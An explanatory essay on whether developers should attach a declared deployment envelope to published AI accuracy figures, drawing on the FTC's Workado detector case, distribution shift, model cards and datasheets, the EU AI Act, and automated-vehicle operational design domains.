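# Whether Developer-Reported Accuracy Figures Should Carry a Declared Deployment Envelope

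## What an accuracy figure says and what it leaves out

An accuracy figure is the percentage of examples with known answers for which a model's output is correct. The developer, whoever builds the model and reports its accuracy, runs this test and publishes the result. The deployer, whoever puts the model to use, usually has different data and conditions, and may get a very different result. Many figures are published without a deployment envelope, which is a statement of the inputs, population, task, settings, users and period for which the reported accuracy should hold.

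### The Workado case

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, settled a case over an advertised accuracy figure. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold an online tool that judged whether a person or an AI program had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

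Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia articles or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. The students tested the model on data they had kept out of training and posted results for academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two. Workado took its 98.3% from the academic results and ran no tests of its own. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy for a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

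When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content and said the product did no better than a coin toss. But 53% is the detection rate on AI-written texts alone. The FTC was correcting a figure that had been stated without its conditions, and its press release left out some of the conditions on its own figure. The coin-toss comparison is fair for a marketer who pastes in AI-written copy to find out whether a detector would notice. For an editor checking submissions from both people and machines, 74.5% is the closer figure.

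The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which commissioners approved 3–0, took effect in August 2025 and lasts 20 years. It bars Workado from making any claim about how well its products detect AI content unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado must keep its test data, a description of how the classes are distributed in them, and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file yearly compliance reports for four years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

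The order does not require Workado to show that reasoning to customers. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a clause requiring the company to post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, but the order the commission issued has no such clause. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the second also wanted the company to post the tool's measured efficacy on its website. The commission declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims already covered the conduct. So Workado must keep something close to a deployment envelope in its files but does not have to publish it.

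Publishing the model's limits did not ensure that customers saw them. The students had posted their weaker results online, where Workado could read them, but the 98.3% figure reached customers without those results.

### Accuracy as an average

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for its correct label. Let P be a distribution: the inputs and labels that turn up in some setting, each with its frequency. Then accuracy is

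A(P) = the probability that f(x) = y, when (x, y) comes from P.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines accuracy in the same way, as the probability of a correct prediction in the underlying distribution, P. A model therefore has an accuracy only with respect to a particular P. A developer who reports a percentage without specifying P has still chosen one implicitly by choosing the test data.

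The dependence is plainer if one sorts the inputs into kinds. Let w₁ be the share of inputs of the first kind and A₁ the model's accuracy on that kind, and so on:

A(P) = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

Suppose that a deployer's text were 20% academic and 80% general, and that the 98% figure held for all academic text. If all the texts came from AI programs, the FTC's headline figure of 53% for general text would apply, and overall accuracy would be 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.62, or 62%. This also requires the 98% to hold for AI-written academic text taken alone. For a mix of human and AI writing like the one the students used, the same model's accuracy would be 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.745, or about 79%.

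This deployer could have worked out very little from the 98% alone. Accuracy on general text could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19.6% to 99.6%. If a developer publishes accuracy for each kind of text, a deployer can estimate overall accuracy, provided that it knows its own mix and the kinds are narrow enough for each figure to hold for the deployer's text.

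Base rates matter as well, meaning how common each label is. Take a detector with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of AI-written texts) and a specificity of 90% (it passes 90% of human ones). In 1,000 texts of which half are AI-written, it flags 450 of the 500 AI texts and 50 of the 500 human texts, so a flag is right 90% of the time. Now let only 2% be AI-written. The detector flags 18 of the 20 AI texts and 98 of the 980 human ones. Of 116 flags, 18 are right, or about 16%. In general, with prevalence π, the chance that a flag is right is

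sensitivity × π ÷ [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a teacher who sees only that figure cannot tell whether most of a tool's accusations are right. When 2% of texts are AI-written, a program that labeled every text human-written would be 98% accurate but would detect none of the AI-written ones.

The Workado numbers illustrate the same thing if we also assume that the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from a single test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The model must then have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts. Its accuracy on non-academic text would be 53% if AI had written all of it and about 92% if AI had written a tenth of it.

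### Held-out test sets and distribution shift

Developers normally measure accuracy on a held-out test set, which is data they kept back from training. They do this because a model can memorise its training examples, and its score on those would then overstate its accuracy on new data. The Norwegian students used a held-out set, and the FTC did not dispute their measurement.

A held-out set also has a known margin of error. For accuracy A on n examples drawn at random, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n). At 98% accuracy on 3,000 examples, that is about a quarter of a percentage point, so a 95% interval extends about half a point either side. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling from one distribution. Developers usually split a single collection into training and test portions, so the held-out set shares the collection's sources, dates and conventions. Even with a very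 narrow interval, the reported accuracy can be 20 points off on a buyer's data.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it meets in use. Much of the technical literature defines it between training and test data, but the idea is the same. *Robustness quantification* (2025) notes that people often ignore the shift by tacitly assuming the two distributions are equal. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and answers changes. Testing a detector on abstracts and then using it on marketing copy mainly involves covariate shift. If a university decided that grammar-checked essays now counted as AI-written, that would be semantic shift. Label shift is the base-rate problem again,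 in which the proportions of the classes change but each class looks as it did before. Lecestre (2025), in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, gives the example of a classifier trained when few people had a disease, which leads to an undercount once more people have it.

Recent tests of AI-text detectors show how much accuracy can vary with the test data. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) reports results for two standard language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The researchers set each detector's cut-off on validation data from that source and kept it fixed, as a deployer without labelled data would have to. RoBERTa's balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 99.5% on held-out answers from the same source and 86.6% on paraphrases, summaries and translations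 within the same dataset. It averaged 77.9% across five other domains, ranging from 92.3% on research abstracts and papers from arXiv to 65.0% on WikiHow articles.

The averages don't show which kind of error each detector makes, which a buyer would care about more. On Wikipedia text, the RoBERTa detector, which scored 99.5% on the home test, passed only 48% of the human writing and flagged the rest as AI. On peer reviews of scientific papers, BERT, which scored 98.3% on the home test, passed every human text but missed half of the AI ones. Nobody could have predicted from the home scores which detector would flag human writing and which would miss AI text.

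Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, found steeper falls. They trained one detector on peer reviews and set its cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. It caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews, but at the same false-alarm rate it caught 3.4% of machine-written texts in a broad collection covering ten kinds of writing and 27 text generators.

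In another experiment, they trained the detector on nine of those ten kinds of writing and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each kind had been the test. The detector gave 60.4% of the human-written samples a probability of at least 95% of being machine text. Nearly all its outputs, 99.4%, were at one extreme of confidence or the other, and only 69% of these were correct. This matters for declared limits because a deployer who watched for uncertain outputs as a sign of trouble would have seen very few.

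Shift does not always lower accuracy, though. Shen and colleagues' detector trained on the broad collection caught 80.1% of machine text on its own test set. They also tested it on an older set of human and ChatGPT answers, where it caught 89.6% on average, again at a 1% false alarm rate, probably because the older set was easier. A deployer should therefore treat accuracy outside the tested conditions as unknown rather than low.

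### What an envelope may specify

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already recommends something similar. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2023) says that accuracy measurements should always come with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and with details of the test method. A fuller envelope could cover seven things. The examples are again text detectors, but the list applies equally to a cancer classifier or a credit model.

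- Inputs: the length, language, format and source of the material. For a detector this includes the programs that produced the machine text. The students had trained on ChatGPT output alone, and Workado named three more systems in its advertisements.
- Population: the people whom the data come from or describe. Good results on abstracts by working scientists leave open how the tool treats schoolchildren, or adults writing in a second language.
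- Task and label definition: what counts as a correct answer. Three of the four benchmarks that Shen and colleagues used have two labels, human and machine. The other has a third label, for text that a person and a machine wrote together. A chatbot-polished essay could be a hit under one scheme and a mistake under the other.
- Decision threshold: the score above which the system flags a text. Anchor, a detector for AI-written peer reviews, caught 63.5% of the reviews that GPT-4o had written when its cut-off allowed one false alarm per thousand human reviews, and 83.7% at five per thousand.
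- Surrounding system: everything between the model and the person reading the result. Workado's tool coloured text red, orange or green sentence by sentence. The students had trained a model that put a text into one of two classes, and their accuracy figures do not transfer automatically to three colours applied to single sentences.
- Users: who reads the output, with what knowledge, and what they do next. The marketer checking AI-drafted copy and the professor grading essays face different base rates, and a wrong flag costs them different things. NIST likewise asks that accuracy measures take account of how people and the system work together.
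- Period: the dates of the test data, and how long the developer stands by the figure. New text generators keep appearing. David (2026), in a University of Waterloo thesis, assembled texts from several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models in order to examine how well detectors carry over from one to the next.

No developer could test every combination of these, so an envelope will always involve some judgement about how far beyond the tested cases the figure applies. A developer can state that judgement and the reasons for it, or leave it out.

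### Conditions tested, intended and permitted

People discussing a model's limits often confuse three sets of conditions. The tested conditions are the data, threshold and software that produced the accuracy figure. The intended conditions are those somebody had in mind for the model. The permitted conditions are those under which a licence, contract or law allows its use.

In the Workado case, the model's intended, tested and permitted uses differed. The students intended their model for academic text but also tested it on other text, which produced the 53.2% figure. Workado intended the same model mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text, but did not test it on such text. andreas122001 (2023), in *roberta-academic-detector*, offers the model on the sharing site Hugging Face under an OpenRAIL licence, a type that generally lets people reuse a model for anything outside a list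 of harmful purposes. Such a licence would ordinarily allow a company to run the model on marketing copy, but it is no assurance that the model works on it.

The opposite mix-up is also possible. A hospital's contract might forbid using a model on children even though the developer tested it on children with good results. A line such as "intended for use by radiologists" states a purpose, which may be based on a trial with radiologists or on no evidence at all.

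A deployment envelope here describes where the reported accuracy holds, so it has to start from the tested conditions. If the developer's intended conditions go further, the developer must support the wider range with an argument or another test. US advertising law already has a weak version of this idea. FTC staff warned in 2023 that a performance claim is deceptive if it holds only for certain types of users or under limited conditions and the seller does not clearly disclose this (guidance summarised in Cooley's *FTC warns to keep your AI claims in check*). The warning applies to sellers whose claims would mislead without the limits, and does not oblige every developer to attach an envelope to every figure.

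### The question and five answers

Some argue that a developer's accuracy figure should always carry a declared deployment envelope, because only the developer knows how the test was run. The developer can record the test's limits in a model card, a short document that travels with the model. A stricter view comes from automated-vehicle engineering and its concept of the operational design domain (the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed). It holds that the system itself should enforce its limits. Many clinical AI researchers rely on local validation, which means testing on the deployer's own data, because no statement from elsewhere can settle how a model will perform in a particular hospital. Opponents of a disclosure requirement argue that it would add costs and boilerplate without making deployers more careful. Others argue that a general-purpose model has no envelope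 to declare, because its developer offers it for an open-ended range of tasks.

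## The case for declaration by the developer

A developer must choose test data, labels and a decision threshold to compute an accuracy figure, so it knows the conditions of its own test. A deployer that receives only the figure cannot infer those conditions. People who want developers to declare a deployment envelope start from this difference in knowledge.

### What each side knows

Proponents also argue from cost. If writing down the test conditions costs the developer c, and finding them out would cost each of n deployers r, declaration is cheaper overall whenever c is less than n × r. For a model with thousands of deployers, this can hold even when c is much larger than r.

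Some facts are nearly impossible to find out afterwards. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) includes datasheets for two well-known datasets, written years after their release. The two were chosen largely because their creators had documented them so well. One was a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee assembled at Cornell University to test whether a program can tell praise from criticism. Its datasheet still lists "unknown" for who collected the reviews and over what period. Pang and Lee could presumably have answered both questions easily when they built the dataset.

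The people who build models and the people who use them are also often strangers. *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that outside suppliers developed and implemented 24% of machine-learning applications in UK financial services. A model may pass through several hands before it reaches a customer, as the students' detector did on its way to Workado's subscribers, and details can be lost at each step.

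*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, warned of a "market for lemons" in AI services, because many buyers lack the expertise to evaluate them. The economist George Akerlof used the term for markets in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Such buyers pay only for average quality, so sellers of better products leave. Suppose one developer tests on messy, realistic data and reports 88% accuracy, while a rival tests a worse model on clean data and reports 97%. A buyer who sees only the scores will choose the rival. If both developers have to describe their test data, the first has a chance to explain why its number is lower.

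The developer usually cannot say what mix of inputs a particular deployer will have, or which kinds of error will hurt that deployer most. The deployer knows these things or can find them out, but it needs the developer's information to compare with its own.

Low cost is also a stronger argument for requiring developers to state what they tested than for requiring them to test more. A developer that has run a test already has the name of the dataset, the dates and the threshold in its files, and only has to publish them. Measuring accuracy by age group or type of camera would cost more, because somebody must first label the test data by age or camera.

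### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release a one- to two-page record with every trained model. The proposal was a response to cases in which people discovered a model's errors only when they were harmed by them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women.

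Under *intended use*, the developer names the tasks and users it had in mind, and the uses it considers out of scope. The researchers modelled the out-of-scope list on warning labels for food and toys. They give the example of a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A deployer can check its own texts against that limit before running the model. The developer may define the intended uses as broadly or as narrowly as it likes.

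*Factors* are things that might change the model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or microphone, the lighting, or the humidity. The developer lists the factors that could foreseeably matter and the factors it tested, and should explain any difference between the two lists. This section comes closer than any other on the card to marking the limits of a deployment envelope, because factors that appear only on the first list are untested.

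Under *metrics*, the developer reports which measures it used and why, the decision threshold, and the uncertainty in the results. For a classifier, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting every type of error, since different people care about different ones. The operator of a surveillance camera, for example, wants few missed detections, while the people it films want few false ones. For digital cards, they suggest a slider that lets readers change the threshold and see how the error rates change.

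The *evaluation data* field covers the datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any preprocessing. Preprocessing matters because a developer who drops every image without a face makes the test easier than real use with a live camera. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a second, harder test set in some cases. For example, the developer of a model for a workplace whose staff are much alike might test it on people like the staff, then on children, the elderly and others from outside. Mitchell and colleagues want the same detail about the training data, but accept that a company may keep most of it secret.

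The *results by subgroup* should cover both single factors and combinations, because a model can perform poorly on a combination even when its results for each single factor look fine. For example, a model might be 95% accurate for younger men and older women but 85% accurate for older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, accuracy is 90% for men, women, the young and the old, so a developer who broke the results down by sex and age separately would find no difference.

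Under the last heading, *Caveats and recommendations*, the developer lists groups missing from the test data, further tests that the results suggest, and what an ideal test set would contain.

### What an average hides in the smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. They trained and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and broke the results down by age and sex. The card gives four error rates:

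- the false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling
- the false negative rate, the share of smiling faces that it misses
- the false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong
- the false omission rate, the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

All four lie between 4% and 14% when the decision threshold is 0.5. If both the false positive and false negative rates stay within that range, accuracy must lie between 86% and 96%. A small group at the bottom of that range would barely lower the average. If 5% of the photographs came from a group with 86% accuracy and the rest had 96%, overall accuracy would be 95.5%.

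The researchers found two patterns that a single accuracy figure would have concealed. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so a "smiling" label was more likely to be wrong when the model gave it to an older man. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed a larger share of their smiles.

Even accuracy reported separately for each group could fail to show the first pattern, because base rates can differ between groups. In an invented example that stays within the card's range, two groups of 1,000 photographs each have a false positive rate of 6% and a false negative rate of 10%, but half the people in group A are smiling and only 30% of those in group B are.

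| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 500 | 300 |
| Smiles correctly labelled | 450 | 270 |
| Unsmiling faces labelled as smiling | 30 | 42 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.8% |

The model is more accurate on Group B, but its "smiling" labels are wrong more than twice as often there. Older men might have a high false discovery rate because few of them smile in the test photographs, because the model misreads their faces, or both. A deployer would want to know which, since the first cause depends on how often people smile in the deployer's own photographs, while the second would persist wherever the model was used.

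The card is just as useful for showing what the researchers didn't test. They list race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that could matter, and explain that no public dataset of smiles had the labels they needed. A company whose customers mostly have dark skin would learn from the card that the error rates may not apply to them, which it could not have learned from an accuracy figure of 92% alone.

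A second card, for a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is, illustrates why an envelope should include the date and version. Google's sister company Jigsaw built the classifier. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while its fifth treated such terms much more equally. A deployer could learn little about one of these versions from an accuracy figure for the other.

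### Datasheets and FactSheets

A datasheet describes a dataset, much as a model card describes a model. Gebru and colleagues took the name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They wrote questions for each stage of a dataset's life, from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. Several are directly relevant to a deployment envelope: whether the data are a representative sample of something larger, which subpopulations they include and in what shares, when they date from, who labelled them, and which tasks they should not be used for.

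The other worked example in "Datasheets for Datasets" is Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs that the University of Massachusetts released in 2007 for research on face recognition. Of the people in it, 77.5% are male, 83.5% are white and 1.57% are aged 20 or under. If people aged 20 or under made up the same share of a test, a model could fail on all of them and still score over 98%. A deployer can therefore use a datasheet to see how little an accuracy figure depends on a particular group.

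A datasheet cannot tell the deployer how accurate a model is for a given group, because it contains no model results. But it can set rules for reporting them. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild includes instructions for researchers to run ten rounds of testing, report the average accuracy with its standard error, and state which of two training procedures they followed. A datasheet also does not prove that the data are as described, and Gebru and colleagues say they did not intend it to verify a dataset's composition.

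The figures on age, sex and race also complicate the claim that the developer knows best. The dataset's creators did not have them. Researchers at Michigan State University paid online workers to judge each face by eye and published the figures in 2014, seven years after the dataset's release. Developers know which data they used but may know much less about what it contains, especially when they collected it from the web.

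Arnold and colleagues designed their FactSheet for a whole AI service, which may combine several models behind one interface, so it covers the surrounding system better than a model card does. They based it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, used in telecommunications and transport, in which a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets a standard. The supplier usually runs the tests itself. In the FactSheet, the supplier is asked what performance to expect on data distributed differently from the test data, and thus how far the accuracy figure extends. The supplier may add test results later but may not delete old ones, and any change to the service requires a new version of the document.

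The FactSheets paper proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first, and predicted that competition would make them common, as it did for energy-efficiency labels on appliances. But the paper opposed letting suppliers choose their own metrics and test conditions, because a supplier could pick the ones that made its service look best.

### The duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems fall under either Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, or Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys. Article 15 of the Act requires the provider (the Act's word for the developer) to declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.

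The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that a deployer can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. This is close to a deployment envelope, and unlike the FTC's rule against misleading claims, it applies whether or not anyone has advertised the system.

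| Part of the envelope | Model card | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Factors (instruments, environment); out-of-scope uses | Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" |
| Population | Factors (groups); results by subgroup | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
| Task and label definition | Intended use; evaluation data | Intended purpose |
| Decision threshold | Metrics | No separate item |
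| Surrounding system | No separate field | Hardware needed; human oversight measures |
| Users | Primary intended users | No separate item |
| Period | Model date and version | Expected lifetime; maintenance |

The words "when appropriate" give providers considerable discretion over what to report, including results by subgroup, which were the most informative part of the smile detector's card. The instructions also go to deployers, and Article 13 does not require the provider to publish them.

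None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for products in Annex I. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council agreed to one in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The duties do not apply to a system put on the market before the date they take effect for it, unless its provider later changes the design significantly. A company that starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers for years without declaring its accuracy under the Act. If it built the tool for public authorities, it would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

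Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Without a standard, a provider must decide for itself what counts as an adequate statement of accuracy. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote a non-binding guide to accuracy to fill the gap, and listed the European standard on accuracy and robustness as still under development. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, attributes much of the difficulty to the Act's breadth, since the same few sentences must cover very different techniques and uses. Article 15, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy but sets no deadline.

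### Where declarations fall short

Developers write most of a model card in their own words, so they can fill in the test set field with a paragraph that gives dates and sources, or with just "various web sources". Many leave it blank. A study of some 32,000 model cards found that developers were especially likely to skip the sections on limitations and evaluation.

Nobody has to check what developers write in a model card. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to stop developers from presenting results misleadingly, whether deliberately or accidentally.

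Intended use is the field most open to abuse, because a developer can fill it in without testing anything. Even in the researchers' own examples, the intended uses go beyond what was tested. Their smile-detection card lists describing photographs to blind people as one intended use, but they tested the model only on pictures of celebrities. Photographs that blind people take with their phones are probably darker and worse framed. The toxicity card says the classifier is for supporting human moderators, but they tested it on artificial sentences made by swapping identity terms into templates.

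In fairness to model cards, both gaps are visible only because the researchers declared the test data next to the intended use, and on the toxicity card they also warned that the test sentences covered a narrow range. A reader who compares the two fields can see the gaps, but someone who reads only the first few lines, where the intended uses are, would think the model suits uses nobody had tested.

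### Standard fields, audits and liability

One remedy is to replace free text with fields that are harder to fill in vaguely. Google's *Data Cards* (2022), a template for documenting datasets, has fixed choices for some items. Writers are instructed not to delete the choices they leave unselected, so readers can see what was passed over. US rules for health software have also relied on a fixed list of items. But the Google template still uses free text for suitable and unsuitable uses, and writers are asked only for known ones, since nobody could list every possible use.

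*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) requires anyone who marks a dataset as suited to a purpose, such as pre-training a model, to cite the passage in the dataset's paper that supports the claim and explain the reasoning. The same rule would suit the intended-use field of a model card, where the developer would cite a test result for each use or write "untested". Developers could then no longer imply that they had run a test when they hadn't, though the tests themselves would be no better.

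Fixed fields can let developers complete a declaration without much thought. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their work while they could still change it. Arnold and colleagues hoped to generate most of a FactSheet automatically as developers build the service. The second approach seems better overall for a deployment envelope, because software can record facts such as the threshold and the test dates. But how far the figure applies beyond the tested conditions is a judgement, so a paragraph of reasoning is more useful for that part than a ticked box.

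Audits are a further safeguard, but their value depends on what the auditor examines. *AI Data Development* (2025) offers a scorecard that gives a dataset's documentation 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. Barclay and colleagues devised a metric for how visible the contributions to a model are, and tried it on models from two public archives. Auditors could use scores like these to identify empty or evasive documents, but a clearly stated falsehood would still receive full marks.

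Somebody has to repeat the test to catch a false figure. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to include publicly available data in their evaluations, partly so that others can run further benchmarks. Arnold and colleagues thought that if standards defined each metric precisely enough, buyers could reproduce the results themselves, and most services could do without compulsory outside testing. They expected third-party certification only where the stakes are highest, and compared it with the United States rules for children's products, which require testing by an approved laboratory. The AI Act also makes limited use of outside assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, so the maker of a hiring tool will do its own assessment.

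The remaining consideration is liability. In *Recital 74* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, legislators urge providers to state their performance figures without misleading anyone. Under *Article 99*, reproduced on the same site, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those obligations will include the duties on accuracy once they apply. A provider that gives the authorities misleading information when they ask for it faces a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or a share of its turnover. Buyers could also enforce a declaration themselves if it were part of their contract, and Arnold and colleagues suggest basing service contracts on FactSheets.

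Liability works best against precise statements. A regulator can test a developer's claim of 98% accuracy on blog posts, but has little to test if the developer says that the model is "suitable for a wide range of text". A law that punished false statements without requiring specific ones would therefore reward vagueness, which is a reason to combine liability with compulsory fields.

Developers will be careful about what they put in writing. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk. They saw the effect when they tested their questions at two large US technology companies, where product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. The researchers split up the section and, after outside lawyers had commented, replaced the questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance with factual ones that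 a team could answer without making a legal judgement.

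## The case for limits that the system enforces

A model card or a set of instructions only works if somebody reads it and acts on it. Engineers who build automated vehicles write down the conditions a system can handle, but they also make the system check for those conditions and stop when they no longer hold. In their view, a deployment envelope should be built into the product as well as stated to readers.

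### The operational design domain

Vehicle engineers call the written conditions an operational design domain, or ODD. The engineering society SAE International defines it in standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". According to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, an ODD can restrict weather, place and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent.

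An operational design domain (ODD) is defined by what a system is designed to handle, so it starts as a list of intended conditions. The developer still has to test the system across those conditions before an accuracy figure or crash rate applies to them. If software then blocks use under any other conditions, the intended, tested and permitted conditions are the same, unlike those for Workado's detector.

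J3016 also sorts driving systems by how much they leave to a person. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD, and the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its ODD. Level 5 has no ODD limits. ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying ODDs, therefore applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*.

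ISO 34503 and the British specification PAS 1883 group the conditions into three classes. *Scenery* covers the area, roads, junctions and structures, including temporary ones such as roadworks. *Environmental conditions* cover weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connections. *Dynamic elements* cover other traffic and the vehicle's own motion.

ODDs vary a great deal in width. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a driverless vehicle that keeps to a single area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing, contrasts a shuttle on fixed city routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system for dry, divided roads. A short ODD for an imagined driverless taxi service might look like this:

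| Class | Condition | How the system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped zone of 40 square kilometres; no tunnels or level crossings | Satellite position and map |
| Scenery | Paved streets with limits up to 35 mph; no roadworks that close a whole carriageway | Map, cameras, city notices |
| Environment | Dry to moderate rain; no snow or ice | Rain and temperature sensors, forecasts |
| Environment | Visibility of at least 150 metres; daylight or street lighting | Cameras, lidar (laser ranging), light sensor |
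| Environment | Working data link to support staff | Modem |
| Dynamic | Ordinary traffic, including cyclists and pedestrians; no police directing traffic by hand | Cameras and lidar |
| Dynamic | Speed up to 30 mph, with all sensors healthy | Vehicle self-tests |

Most of these rows are specific enough for an engineer to turn into a yes-or-no check, unlike "suitable for urban use". A developer publishing an accuracy figure for pedestrian detection, for example, would still have to add what counts as a detection, the decision threshold and the software version.

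### At the boundary

Under a University of York guide, an automated vehicle should drive safely within its defined conditions and detect when they no longer hold. It must then hand control to a driver or reach a minimum-risk condition. If the imagined taxi meets fog that falls outside its conditions, for example, it might stop at the roadside.

1. Monitoring: the software keeps comparing its position, sensor readings and state of repair with the ODD. It can foresee some exits, because the edge of the service area is on the map. Fog gives much less notice.
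2. Detection: estimated visibility falls towards 150 metres. Engineers may set the alarm slightly inside the limit, and wait for several low readings so that a puff of exhaust does not stop the car. Waiting uses up some of the warning time.
3. Response: the taxi slows down and looks for somewhere to stop. A Level 3 car would ask its driver to take over.
4. Fallback: if there is no driver, or the driver does not respond, the system makes a minimal-risk stop. That means pulling over if it can, and otherwise stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on, which has dangers of its own.
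5. Recovery: the taxi waits until the fog clears, or until staff come for the passengers.

Step 3 takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, generally gives a driver at least ten seconds after a takeover request before the car may begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre. At 70 mph, a car travels about 313 metres in ten seconds. If the car detects fog only on entering it, it has to drive that distance outside its ODD. The stated limits must therefore be somewhat narrower than the conditions the developer tested.

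The monitor can also make mistakes, and if it is a trained model, its accuracy figure also depends on conditions. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) left neural-network detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own operational design domain (ODD).

### Autopilot outside its stated conditions

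A driverless taxi company decides where its cars operate, and passengers cannot direct them outside the approved area. But a customer who owns a car with a driver-assistance system can try to switch it on anywhere. Tesla enforced some limits on Autopilot, its Level 2 system, and documented others without enforcing them.

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot order changes, found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps. The road near Williston had junctions and private driveways. Tesla's software took account of seat belts, speed and whether there was a vehicle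 ahead, but did not restrict Autopilot by class of road, although the system had the satellite and map data to identify the class.

During 37 minutes of automated driving, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not follow it. Clearer wording might have helped if he did not know the guidance, but a check on road class would have kept Autopilot off either way.

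In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit their driving systems to the conditions they were designed for. It asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to verify the safeguards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had already argued that driving systems should "self-enforce their use within the operational design domain".

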